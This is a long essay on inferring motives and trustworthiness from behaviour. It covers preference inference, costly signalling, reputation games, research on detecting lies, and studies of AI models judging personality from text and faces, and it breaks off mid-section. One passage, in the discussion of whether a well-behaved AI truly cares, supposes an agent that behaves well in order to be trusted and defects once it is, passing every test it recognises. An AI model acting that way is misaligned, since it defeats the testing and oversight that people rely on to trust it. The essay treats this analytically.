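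Plato's *Republic* gives an extreme case. Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that anyone with such a ring would act unjustly, because people are just only for fear of the consequences. The ring would create a perfect diagnostic situation for justice, since it removes every reason to behave well except caring about justice. But if an observer could see the wearer, the wearer would have those other reasons again.

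The die-roll tasks come close to the ring of Gyges because no participant can be caught lying. But because lies can't be detected, a single answer reveals little about the person who gave it.

### The same conduct from opposite goals

We can, at least in principle, tell the shopkeeper's motives apart by watching him in enough different circumstances. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how an AI system might work out what people want from what they do, and described a harder case in which no amount of watching would help.

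In their argument, a policy is a complete account of what an agent does in every possible situation. A reward function scores each act in each situation by how much the agent wants it. A planner is the agent's way of turning those scores into acts, including its mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out the other two, like someone who knows that a product is 12 and has to guess the factors.

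Take a colleague who returns excess change every time, whether or not anyone is watching. At least three explanations fit.

| Score for returning | Score for keeping | How the colleague chooses | What the colleague does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Takes the act with the higher score | Returns the change |
| −1 | +1 | Takes the act with the lower score | Returns the change |
| 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit of returning it | Returns the change |

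In the first row, the colleague wants the waiter to have the money and is good at getting what they want. In the second, the colleague wants to keep the money and fails every time. In the third, the colleague has no preference either way. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, including those nobody has seen, so even a lifetime of observation would not show which one is right.

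This holds for any goal, because Armstrong and Mindermann can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores the scores and simply produces the observed policy. The choice of goal matters in practice. A helper who believes the first row will protect the waiter's money, while one who believes the second will help the colleague keep it. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if a helper cannot rule out any goal, then whatever the helper does, it will fall short of the best result under some goal by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

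### Why simplicity does not choose

An observer who prefers the simplest explanation still cannot rule out the perfect failure, absurd as it may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward function. Turning the first row of the table into the second takes only two minus signs, one in front of the scores and one in front of the planner. The two programs are therefore almost equally long, even though their goals are exact opposites.

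The explanation from pure habit is even simpler. Any pair that explains the conduct also generates the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit pair consists of the policy and a reward function that is zero everywhere, which adds almost no complexity, so it is close to the simplest possible explanation.

They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than this. It would have to specify every human bias and its strength, and people from different cultures disagree about which choices are irrational. Nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting it from behaviour. But they offer this part as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step. Human behaviour is itself very complex, so a reasonable explanation may be very complex and still be the simplest available.

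Critics have also objected that the same reasoning would undermine physics. A physicist explains events by initial conditions and laws, but could instead posit an empty beginning and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happened. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that follows up the paper, points out that an engineer can use either of two physical theories if they make the same predictions. But someone choosing how to help the colleague needs to know whether the colleague wants to return the money or keep it, even if both explanations predict the same behaviour.

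The objection weakens the claim about habit, but it doesn't affect the argument from the two minus signs. That argument is enough to support the main conclusion, that we can't infer what an agent values from its conduct and a preference for simpler explanations alone.

### Which assumptions would choose

Observers need some assumption about how goals and conduct are connected, and they cannot get it from the conduct itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. The most obvious is that people are at least roughly competent at getting what they want, especially when the choice is easy.

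AI researchers often write this assumption as a formula in which

probability of an act ∝ e^(value of the act)

so that people usually choose what they value more, but not always. Suppose that the colleague either values returning the change at 1 and keeping it at 0, or the other way round. On the first supposition, the colleague returns it 73% of the time, and on the second 27%. One return gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of the first, and five returns give about 148. The perfect failure, which no observation could touch before, is now very unlikely after a week of lunches.

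The assumption misleads when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A colleague who never counts their change will keep the extra money every time they are given too much, and under the formula, each occasion will count as further evidence of greed. An observer can avoid this by allowing for inattention, but that requires another assumption about how inattentive people are.

Once an observer assumes that people are ordinarily competent, simplicity again helps in choosing between explanations of their behaviour. Suppose someone says they care about the poor, but gives little, and only when others can see. An observer who believes them needs a separate excuse for each time they could have given and didn't, so it is simpler to suppose that they want to look generous.

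*Using lying to detect human values* proposes assuming instead that people who lie about their values give the same signs as people who lie about facts. An AI system could then learn to recognise factual lies, which researchers can check, and apply what it learned to statements such as "I value honesty". The proposal depends on being able to detect lies. It also fails for people who sincerely believe they are kinder than their conduct shows, and evidence from the Amsterdam students suggests such people are common.

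Looking at how an agent reaches its decisions can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same call either way, but someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. That would reveal her motive, if they understood correctly what each part of the reasoning stood for.

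Without such access, people would normally watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. This works because they already assume she can pursue a goal competently. People share many such assumptions, which is probably why they often agree about what someone else wants. The assumptions are reasonable when the target's mind works much like the observer's, but less so when it was built differently, as a language model's was.

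### Does the motive matter if the conduct is right?

A behaviourist would reply that worrying about motives is misplaced. This reply comes up in debates about whether a well-behaved AI system "truly cares" about human values or only imitates caring. Behaviourists would instead ask when a system that cared would act differently from one that had only learned to imitate caring. If they would never act differently, behaviourists see nothing left to worry about.

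A colleague who wants to keep the money but always fails will return it in every situation, so anyone deciding whether to leave them alone with the cash box can ignore the difference between them and an honest colleague. If good advice could help them succeed, they would start keeping money after receiving it, and the difference would show in their behaviour.

The reply is less helpful about situations that have not happened yet. Suppose an observer has seen a colleague return excess change twenty times, always with someone else at the table. "Returns the change" and "returns the change when somebody is watching" both fit the record, but they give different predictions for the colleague's first lunch alone. The observer has to decide whether to trust the colleague with the cash box today, before seeing what happens at that lunch, even if a behaviourist can count the difference as one of conduct.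 If 60 in 100 people who return money in company would also return it when alone, the probability that this colleague would do so is 60% after twenty lunches in company and still 60% after forty.

A guess about motive lets an observer use what they have seen to predict what someone will do in situations they have not seen. If the colleague once went back alone to a restaurant in another town to return some money, concern for the waiter becomes a better explanation than concern for appearances, and it predicts honesty with the cash box too. Behaviourists are right that someone deciding whom to trust needs to care about motives only as far as they affect conduct, but motives affect it a great deal, since most of that conduct lies in the future.

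For other purposes, motives matter even when behaviour would never differ. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes predicting what people will do from finding out what they want in order to satisfy it, and a helper needs to do the second. For Kant, only the shopkeeper who acts from duty deserves moral credit.

The hardest case for behaviourism is an agent that behaves well in order to be trusted and plans to stop once it is. It will pass every test it recognises, so testers also need evidence of how it reaches its decisions.

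## Can visible goodness be faked?

Anyone who plans to abuse a position of trust has to get it first, and the obvious way is to behave as a trustworthy person would. For example, a colleague who wants sole charge of the cash box can return excess change at every lunch until they are given the box. Observers are safe from such imitation only if behaving well requires the imitator to give up more than they gain, or if something the imitator can't control reveals the pretence.

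### When imitation costs too much

Economists call an act a costly signal if it reveals a quality because people who lack that quality would find the act too expensive. Michael Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with education as his example. If less able people find a degree much harder to earn, employers can infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. For trustworthiness the condition is

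cost to the trustworthy < reward for being believed < cost to imitators

Suppose a sports club picks its treasurer from members who have done a year of unpaid bookkeeping, and the post is worth £500 to any member. Someone who cares about the club partly enjoys the work, so the year costs them the equivalent of £200. Someone who cares only about the post finds it tedious, so the year costs them £900. The first gains £300 by volunteering, while the second would lose £400. Only members who care about the club volunteer, so the club can trust anyone who does.

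Now suppose the post is worth £2,000. The devoted member gains £1,800 and the imitator £1,100, so both volunteer, and the club can't tell them apart by who volunteers. Devoted members still have to do the bookkeeping, because the club wouldn't consider anyone who refused.

Imitators face different costs, so in practice the information would be lost gradually. The table assumes that 60 in 100 members are trustworthy and that imitators' costs for the year are spread evenly between £500 and £1,300.

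| Value of the post | Trustworthy members who volunteer | Imitators who volunteer | Chance that a volunteer is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | None | None | No volunteers |
| £500 | All | None | 100% |
| £700 | All | 25% | 86% |
| £900 | All | 50% | 75% |
| £1,300 | All | All | 60% |

A visible good act is evidence of good character only if it is harder for a dishonest person than for an honest one. A £500 donation costs every member the same, and a thief may give it more readily than an honest member because he expects to get the money back. Kind words take little effort from anyone, and a chatbot trained to please produces them for every user.

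The reward is rarely equal either. If the imitator also expects to steal £600, a post worth £500 to anyone else is worth £1,100 to him, so a year of bookkeeping that costs him £900 becomes worthwhile. Costly signals therefore tend to fail where a betrayal would do the most damage. The club could fix this one by requiring two signatures on every payment, which makes the post less valuable to a thief but not to an honest treasurer.

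### A good record as an investment

Behaving well can also benefit a selfish person over time. In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published models of how a self-interested player builds a reputation. Their example was an established firm facing one new competitor after another. A price war against the first newcomer loses money, but it may persuade later ones that the firm always fights. For this to work, newcomers need only a slight suspicion at the outset that such firms exist.

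The same reasoning applies to honesty. Suppose a builder will do 100 identical jobs for 100 customers, one after another, and then retire. Each customer knows how the builder treated earlier customers and decides whether to pay in advance. If the customer pays and the builder does the work, each gains £100. If the builder keeps the money without doing the work, he gains £200 and the customer loses £100. Five percent of builders would always do the work, and the rest care only about money.

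A selfish builder will cheat the last customer, so that customer pays in advance only if the builder is at least 50% likely to be honest. The second-to-last customer will pay at 25%, because a selfish builder who cheats now loses the chance to cheat the last customer. He will sometimes do the work to keep that chance. Each additional customer halves the required probability, so with five customers left it is about 3%. That is below the 5% of builders who are honest, so customers pay in advance until the last few jobs. A selfish builder therefore does the first 95 jobs without fail.

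| Jobs done properly so far | Chance that the builder is honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 95 | 5% |
| 96 | 6.25% |
| 97 | 12.5% |
| 98 | 25% |
| 99 | 50% |

The next customer can't tell from a builder's first 95 good jobs whether the builder is honest, because a selfish builder would have done them too. The four good jobs after that are informative, because some selfish builders would have taken the money by then. A treasurer's 300 clean handovers rule out a high rate of random theft, but not the possibility that the treasurer is waiting to steal.

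Real cheats are seldom this patient, so a long clean record does screen out the careless and the impulsive. The model also depends on an end that everyone can foresee. If the builder never plans to retire, he may never have a reason to cheat, and his customers are as well off as if he were honest. They have reason to worry when he is about to leave town, or when someone offers him a deposit larger than all the future business he could lose.

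### Emotions that are hard to control

The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions keep people honest even when cheating would be profitable and safe. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating keeps a promise and gives up the profit. But if others can recognise this trait, they will choose that person as a partner in ventures that require trust, and over a lifetime the person may earn more than a cheat.

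The theory works only if the emotion is visible and hard to fake. Frank pointed to blushing, changes in the voice and facial muscles that few people can move at will. These meet the condition for a costly signal because they appear without effort in people who feel the emotion and are almost impossible for others to learn to produce.

Biologically minded critics reply that mimics should evolve, as hoverflies evolved to look like wasps without having a sting. People who looked sincere but had no conscience would be trusted and could profit by cheating, so they should have more descendants, and a sincere look should gradually stop being evidence of a conscience.

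Frank argued that cheats and honest people can coexist because looking closely at a partner takes effort. In his prisoner's dilemma experiment, two cooperators earned $2 each, and a cooperator who met a defector got nothing. With those payoffs, a cooperator who could pay 50 cents to find out reliably what a partner is like, and so deal only with other cooperators, would earn $1.50. A cooperator who doesn't check earns $2 multiplied by the share of cooperators in the population, which is less than $1.50 if that share is below 75%. Cooperators then check, and defectors can deal only with one another, earning $1 each. If the share is above 75%, checking isn't worth the 50 cents, so cooperators stop and defectors prosper. The population therefore settles at about 75% cooperators.

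This explains why cheats don't disappear, but it assumes that checking works, which the critics doubt. If mimicry were perfect, nobody would gain by paying the 50 cents to check. Frank's argument therefore requires mimics to be less skilled at faking than observers are at detecting them, which experiments can test. The prisoner's dilemma studies that Sparks and colleagues pooled give him modest support, since players' predictions beat chance even though defectors had a reason to look cooperative.

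### How visible a disposition has to be

The philosopher David Gauthier worked out how visible a moral disposition must be for it to be rational to acquire one. Thomas Hobbes had imagined a "Foole" who asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him, and had answered that people need a sovereign to enforce their agreements. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without a sovereign. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, he argued that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because doing so brings the best results one can practically get.

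If dispositions were completely visible, cooperators would do better than everybody else, because they would find one another and shut the others out. They would lose this advantage if dispositions were invisible. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

He set the payoffs at 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 when neither cooperates and 0 for being exploited. These are the dollar payoffs of Frank's experiment divided by three. Let r be the share of the population disposed to cooperate with others of their kind, p the chance that two such people recognise each other, and q the chance that a cooperator who meets a defector is taken in. Everyone can count on 1/3. A cooperator gains another 1/3 on meeting and recognising a fellow cooperator, and loses 1/3 on being exploited,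 so

cooperator's average = 1/3 + (r × p)/3 − ((1 − r) × q)/3

A defector gains 2/3 on meeting a cooperator and taking them in, so

defector's average = 1/3 + 2 × (r × q)/3

The cooperator does better if r × p − (1 − r) × q is greater than 2 × r × q, which rearranges to

p / q > 1 + 1/r

Cooperation is harder to justify when fewer people cooperate. When half the population cooperates (r = 1/2), mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as being exploited. If p is .6 and q is .2, for example, the ratio is exactly 3 and both kinds of people average .40. The ratio must exceed 11 when only one person in ten cooperates, and it must exceed 2 even when nearly everybody does.

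Gauthier assumed that when two cooperators fail to recognise each other, neither cooperates. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the case where one cooperates and the other exploits them by accident. With these payoffs, such accidents don't harm cooperators on average, because one gets 1 and the other 0, an average of 1/2, compared with 1/3 each when neither cooperates. If each cooperator recognises the other independently, the same formula holds with p as the chance that a given cooperator recognises the other. This condition is easier to meet than one that requires the same chance of mutual recognition.

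Even on this easier version, people don't seem to be translucent enough. At the 60% accuracy of the prisoner's dilemma studies, p is .6 and q is .4, a ratio of 1.5. Gauthier's payoffs require a ratio above 2 even in the most favourable population. A cooperator could raise the ratio by trusting only the most convincing partners, but would then cooperate with hardly anyone.

Other payoffs require less accuracy. If mutual cooperation were worth .9 and mutual defection .1, the required ratio with half the population cooperative would fall to 1.25, and 60% accuracy would be enough. An honest disposition can therefore benefit the person who has it, even if others often misjudge it, when working together produces a great deal and cheating adds little.

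Franssen's deeper criticism is that Gauthier's reasoning suits only a single rational actor joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition strategically, a newcomer can't treat the share of cooperators as fixed. The chance of being deceived isn't fixed either, because people who profit from looking cooperative will work at it.

### Lies and demeanour

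Psychologists have tested lying more than any other form of faked goodness. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged the truths and lies of 4,435 others. The judges did not know the speakers and had no training or equipment. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 speakers, who each talked for just under a minute.

Judges correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Group accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%, but much of that spread was sampling error, and fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%. Judges recognised 61.3% of truths but only 47.6% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

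A judge's verdict of "lie" is almost worthless as evidence. Judges called 47.6% of lies and 38.7% of truths lies, a likelihood ratio of 1.23. If one statement in ten is a lie, that verdict raises the probability that a statement is a lie from 10% to 12%.

Bond and DePaulo also report the result as a correlation of about .21, which they note is larger than most effects in social psychology. But they calculated it relative to the differences among judges, so it shows that judges beat chance fairly dependably, though not necessarily by much. Putting .21 into the hit-rate formula would give about 60%, well above the judges' actual hit rate.

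Most of the experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies, but most of what people hear in everyday life is true. People judge truths more accurately than lies, so if nine statements in ten were true, their accuracy would rise to about 60% without any improvement in skill. Someone who believed everything would score 90%. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), the most recent reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, focuses on this difference in accuracy and on the even split that produces the familiar 54%.

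People don't notice how poorly they detect lies. *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026) tested 330 adults aged 18 to 91 with videos of a person describing a picture truthfully or falsely. Younger and older adults both scored around chance and overestimated their accuracy. They also said they relied more on how a speaker behaved than on what the speaker said.

### Why demeanour reveals so little

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people miss lies more because there is little to see than because they look for the wrong things. The usual explanation is that they rely on signs such as shifty eyes and would do better if taught the right ones. The earlier meta-analysis *Cues to deception* (2003) covered 158 possible signs of lying, many of which had no discernible link with it. On average, liars were somewhat tenser and less forthcoming, and their stories had fewer of the small imperfections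 that true stories contain.

Even those faint signs may partly reflect a bias in what gets published. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes a simulation in which journals slightly favoured positive results. Under that assumption, the published evidence looks just as it would if people could not use any cue to spot a lie. The cues that researchers have studied most have the least evidence in their favour.

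Trained analysts do a little better by working through a written statement. In the most widely used method, they look for features that are supposed to come from real memories, such as unexpected complications or an admission of having forgotten something. Brennen and Magnussen report that, even on a favourable estimate of the method's accuracy, analysts who set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of lies also classify 75% of true statements as lies. If they set it high enough to misclassify only 1% of true statements, they catch fewer than 9% of lies.

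Some researchers think the pessimism has gone too far. *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States* argues that the meta-analysis critics usually cite can't support sweeping conclusions about nonverbal behaviour, and an article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology argues that newer studies with realistic stakes do find differences between liars and truth-tellers. This is plausible, because people in a typical laboratory experiment tell trivial lies at a researcher's request and have little to feel guilty about. *Cues to deception* also found stronger cues when speakers badly wanted to succeed.

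For the same reason, the 54% is not a fair test of Frank's theory, which concerns people who feel bad about betraying someone. But high stakes also affect honest people. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers look more deceptive when they strongly want to be believed, and they suggest this happens to truthful speakers too. An honest suspect who is terrified of being disbelieved may sweat as much as a guilty one, so an interviewer can't rely on signs of fear to tell them apart.

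Some people also look honest or dishonest all the time. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, calls them mismatched because their manner doesn't fit their state of mind. An honest autistic person may seem evasive, and a confident, friendly extravert who supplies plenty of detail may be lying. Levine, a communication researcher, adds that he has no visual memory and so could not honestly give a visually detailed account of something he had witnessed. An observer who took a lack of detail as a sign of lying would mistake his honest account for a lie.

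### Believing people by default

Levine's truth-default theory explains why people don't become more suspicious even though lies are hard to see. He argues that people believe what others tell them without weighing each statement, and don't consider that it might be a lie until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive or a contradiction.

Experiments may overstate how well people catch lies, because asking people whether someone is lying puts them on their guard. According to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, when nobody has raised the possibility of lying, people detect almost no lies as they hear them.

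Levine thinks it is sensible to believe people by default. Most people are honest most of the time, and conversation would hardly be possible if everyone had to verify everything. Markowitz and Levine note in *It's the Situation and Your Disposition* that on any given day most people report telling no lies, while a few tell a disproportionate number. Someone who believes everyone will therefore rarely be wrong about most acquaintances, but will often be wrong about the few who lie frequently.

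The psychologist Chris Street argues instead that people do weigh the evidence. When they have nothing specific to go on, they guess that a statement is true because most statements are. Levine and Street conclude that their theories predict much the same behaviour but explain it by different mechanisms. Under either theory, a practised impostor can easily deceive people who have no reason to doubt him.

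### Why facts beat faces

People are much better at detecting lies when they have relevant background information. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) cites eight experiments in which observers were right 57% of the time when they saw only a speaker's behaviour, and 75% of the time when they also had such information.

In another experiment, observers who saw only the speaker were right about whether the speaker was lying 51% of the time. Observers who also learned whether the speaker had an incentive to lie were right 76% of the time. Those who learned about the incentive but never saw the speaker were right 97% of the time, so watching the speaker led people to override better evidence.

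The 97% is unusually high because, as Markowitz and Levine report, everybody in the experiment with an incentive to lie did so and everybody with an incentive to tell the truth told it. The incentive was therefore a nearly perfect guide to who was lying. Outside the laboratory, many people resist temptation, and an observer who treated every motive as proof would wrongly accuse a lot of them. Still, the drop from 97% to 76% is hard to explain unless faces distract people.

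Evidence from everyday life supports this. Sánchez and colleagues asked 25 Spanish students to report every lie they discovered over ten weeks. The students reported 67 lies, 41 of which they had discovered without suspecting anything beforehand. Of the clues that exposed those 41 lies, 83% were unrelated to the liar's behaviour. Most often, the student came across physical or documentary evidence, or already knew something that contradicted the story. Fewer than half of the 67 lies were discovered within ten minutes.

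The sample is small, and the students could report only lies they had discovered. People may never discover a lie that no document contradicts, so the diary results probably overstate how well facts protect people. But four earlier studies that asked people to recall how they had discovered a lie found almost the same proportion, 82%.

Facts work better than demeanour because they bear directly on whether the statement is true. A nervous voice has many possible causes besides lying. But if a man says he spent Saturday studying and a photograph shows him at a party that night, there are few innocent explanations. As evidence of lying, the nervous voice has a likelihood ratio close to 1, while the photograph has a very high one.

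Checkable claims also restore the difference in risk that makes a signal informative. An honest suspect can safely say she was on the number 25 bus at the time of the burglary, but the driver or a camera could expose a liar who said the same, so a liar is safer claiming to have been alone in her kitchen. Brennen and Magnussen report that truth-tellers offer more verifiable details, though they think the studies are too small, and too dependent on the people who proposed the idea, for police to rely on a count of such details. The difference in risk also disappears if liars learn that nobody checks.

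The best general advice Brennen and Magnussen can find for interviewers is to let people give a free account first, and to introduce independent evidence late and gradually. A guilty person who doesn't know what the interviewer knows may commit to a story that the evidence contradicts. Levine also recommends investigating before interviewing, so that the interviewer knows what to ask. If anything surpasses this approach, Brennen and Magnussen expect it to be automated lie detection.

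A landlord can apply the same method by finding out who owned an applicant's last flat before asking how the tenancy ended. This will expose an applicant who lies about unpaid rent, but not one who has always paid on time in order to get a more valuable flat to sublet illegally, because everything that applicant says about the past is true.

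## Do AI systems read people better than people do?

A landlord who checks an applicant's story has time to look into only a few facts. An AI system could read everything the applicant has posted in ten years, and it would treat the last applicant of the day the same way as the first. *LinkedIn, LinkedIn on the screen*, by Härtel, Schuler and Back, uses a theory called the lens model to explain why both abilities matter. To judge someone accurately from an online profile, an observer needs valid cues and must use them sensitively and consistently. Computers should be more consistent than people, who get tired and change their minds. But a computer that consistently relies on a worthless cue will repeat the same mistake.

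In some studies, computers have predicted people's descriptions of themselves better than their friends could. There is much less evidence that computers can predict who will cheat or keep a promise.

### From Facebook Likes to interviews

The best-known comparison is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). It covered 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits. A computer model predicted their scores from the Facebook pages they had "Liked", and friends of some of the volunteers rated them on a short questionnaire. The model's predictions correlated .56 with the volunteers' self-descriptions, against .49 for the friends' ratings. With ten Likes the model did better than a work colleague, and with 300 it did about as well as a spouse.

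By the rule of dividing r by three, the model would rank about 69% of pairs of people correctly and a friend about 66%, so the difference is small. The comparison also favoured the model. Friends answered only ten questions each, while the model was trained to predict other volunteers' self-descriptions, and the researchers used self-descriptions to grade both. A friend who judged someone more accurately than that person's flattering self-description would have scored lower as a result. However, the model also predicted some outcomes, such as drug use, better than friends did, although volunteers reported many of those outcomes themselves.

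Language models can estimate personality from what people say instead of what they click on. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 American adults, who spoke an average of nearly 3,000 words about their previous day and about stressful or happy events. The researchers compared the models' estimates with each person's answers to a ten-item Big Five questionnaire.

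GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, did very badly when simply asked to score each transcript. Its best correlation was .16, for conscientiousness, and its estimates of extraversion were slightly worse than guessing. Asking it to reason first made almost no difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, its scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were off by more than 1.4 points on average. Giving everybody the average score would have produced a smaller error, since the standard deviations were only 1.30 and 1.13.

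The results were very different after fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on data from 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, its estimates correlated .72 with self-rated conscientiousness and .63 with agreeableness, but they were useless for openness. For extraversion, the correlation was .39 in one run and .17 in the other, although the researchers changed nothing between them.

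The correlation of .72 for conscientiousness is suspiciously high. Two questions can't measure a trait precisely, and the reliability of the conscientiousness score was only .69. Correcting for that would raise the correlation to .72 / √.69, or about .87, far above what spouses achieved in the 2015 study.

The model may have scored well by recognising which group each person belonged to. The transcripts came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from an injury or trauma, first-year students and other local adults. Interviewers asked each group different questions, so a model could easily tell a firefighter from a student. If the groups also differed in how conscientious they considered themselves, giving each person their group's average could produce a good score.

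Another result fits this explanation. A simpler model reached a correlation of .58 for conscientiousness after training on only 82 participants, but did worse after training on 414. It had apparently learned something that was easy to pick up from a few people, as the difference between firefighters and students would be. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that they may have chosen poor settings for this model. Correlations within each group would show which explanation is right.

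### Dark traits and chatbots as judges

StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026) reports on a paper by Maxim Leberecht and three colleagues in the *Journal of Research in Personality*. They tried to predict 266 people's scores on questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate and deceive) from each person's 15 most recent Facebook updates. Seven programs used the same 144 clues, mostly counts of different kinds of words, and each person's age and gender. A program that combines the votes of many simple decision rules made the closest predictions for all three traits.

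The headline overstates the results. The researchers measured error in a way that ranks the programs but does not show how accurate any of them was, and they included no human judges. For Machiavellianism, the trait closest to untrustworthiness, age and gender mattered slightly more than the words in the posts, and an observer could use age and gender without reading the posts.

A study at Mainz University compared human judges with chatbots. Sophie Körner and two colleagues asked 70 people and seven language models to describe themselves in German, questioning each model ten times. Ten people and six chatbots then read the 140 descriptions and rated the writers' traits. According to the university's announcement, *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026), both kinds of judge could draw conclusions about personality from the texts. The chatbots rated the human writers higher than the human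 judges did on some traits, including openness and self-esteem. The announcement doesn't include which kind of judge was more accurate, so it doesn't settle who reads people better.

The study did give figures for another task, telling human authors from AI ones. People were right 83% of the time and chatbots 67%, although the two best chatbots did about as well as the average person. Most of the models it tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

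### Predicting a questionnaire is not predicting conduct

All these studies checked the computer's judgments against self-reports, which may be least reliable for the people with the most to hide. In an interview with Dolan (2026), *Machine-learning models can detect elevated psychopathy and sadism*, the psychologist Liubov Glinkina of HSE University in Saint Petersburg says this is why her team tried an indirect measure.

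Researchers had 200 Russian speakers rate 71 memes and cartoons for how funny and how cruel they were, then used models to predict dark traits from the ratings. The models could identify people with high scores for psychopathy and sadism, and to a lesser degree narcissism, but not Machiavellianism. However, the researchers checked the predictions against a self-report questionnaire, the kind of measure they had set out to avoid. If a manipulative person lied on the questionnaire and the model identified them correctly from their ratings, the prediction would have counted as an error.

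*Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues, 2025), one of the few studies to compare such questionnaires with conduct, found little connection between the two. The researchers recruited 114 Reddit users, who filled in a questionnaire on dark traits and let the researchers collect their comments, about 57,000 in all. People with higher dark-trait scores were more likely to say they behaved uncivilly online, but none of the traits significantly predicted how toxic their comments were or the other features of their language that the researchers measured.

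In this sample of 114 people, actual dark-trait scores did not predict toxic comments, so a program's estimates of those scores would probably have been no more useful. This undermines the common assumption that a program able to predict a dark-trait score can also predict harmful behaviour. However, the study would probably have missed a correlation much below about .25, so a weak connection may exist. Rude comments also differ from theft or broken promises.

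Participants' language did reflect their reports of being uncivil and of being targets of incivility. Their writing was therefore more closely related to how often they said they made uncivil comments on social media than to whether they said they enjoyed cruelty or felt entitled to special treatment. An AI system might also do better if it learned from records of specific behaviour instead of trait scores.

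### Faces that belong to nobody

Language models also judge character from pictures of faces, and they do so more consistently than people. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed models pairs of computer-generated faces. Earlier researchers had altered the faces along a scale so that people tended to see those at one end as more trustworthy or competent than those at the other.

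When Lehr and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which of two people was more or less trustworthy, its answers matched the usual human impression 73% of the time. The figure was 97% when the faces differed most and 53%, about chance, when they differed least. GPT-4o also matched people's impressions of rhesus monkeys, choosing the "nice" monkey as more trustworthy in 66% of trials. When asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme, it picked the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time. The researchers had already excluded questions of this kind that it refused to answer.

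Three newer models judged only competence. The table gives the share of choices in which each model picked the face that people usually see as more competent. The advice was about whom to appoint as university president, whose start-up to invest in and whom to trust with a retirement fund.

| Model | Judging competence | Giving advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
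| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

GPT-5 reasons better than GPT-4o, but it relied on faces more, especially when giving advice. The models may also be more biased than people. Lehr and colleagues estimate from earlier human ratings that a person would pick the expected face about 63% of the time, though they caution that they did not run the same test on people.

These percentages, including GPT-4o's 88%, measure agreement with common human impressions. They don't measure accuracy, because the faces don't belong to real people whose honesty or competence a model could judge correctly.

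PsyPost's *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* describes a study in which ChatGPT compared 360 pairs of photographs of real people for attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness. It agreed with human ratings more than 85% of the time. The researcher had chosen pairs whose ratings were very far apart, which made agreement easier. He or she also had no information about whether the people were trustworthy, so the study could not test whether ChatGPT or the human raters judged trustworthiness correctly.

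A model that only imitates human impressions can't be much more accurate than those impressions. Suppose its ratings correlate at a with people's average impression, and contain no other information about character. Then

correlation with actual trustworthiness = a × (correlation of human impressions with actual trustworthiness)

Foo and colleagues put the figure for people at .14, so even a model with a = .9 would reach only about .13. To do better, it would need to use cues that people overlook. Researchers could look for such cues by training a model on photographs of people whose conduct they know, but the model might learn to recognise mug shots instead, as the students did in Rule and colleagues' experiment.

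### What GPT-4.1 expects of people in a trust game

An observer who knows nothing about a person can still judge them well by knowing how people generally behave. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) examines how much money 20 language models predict players in the trust game will return to the sender.

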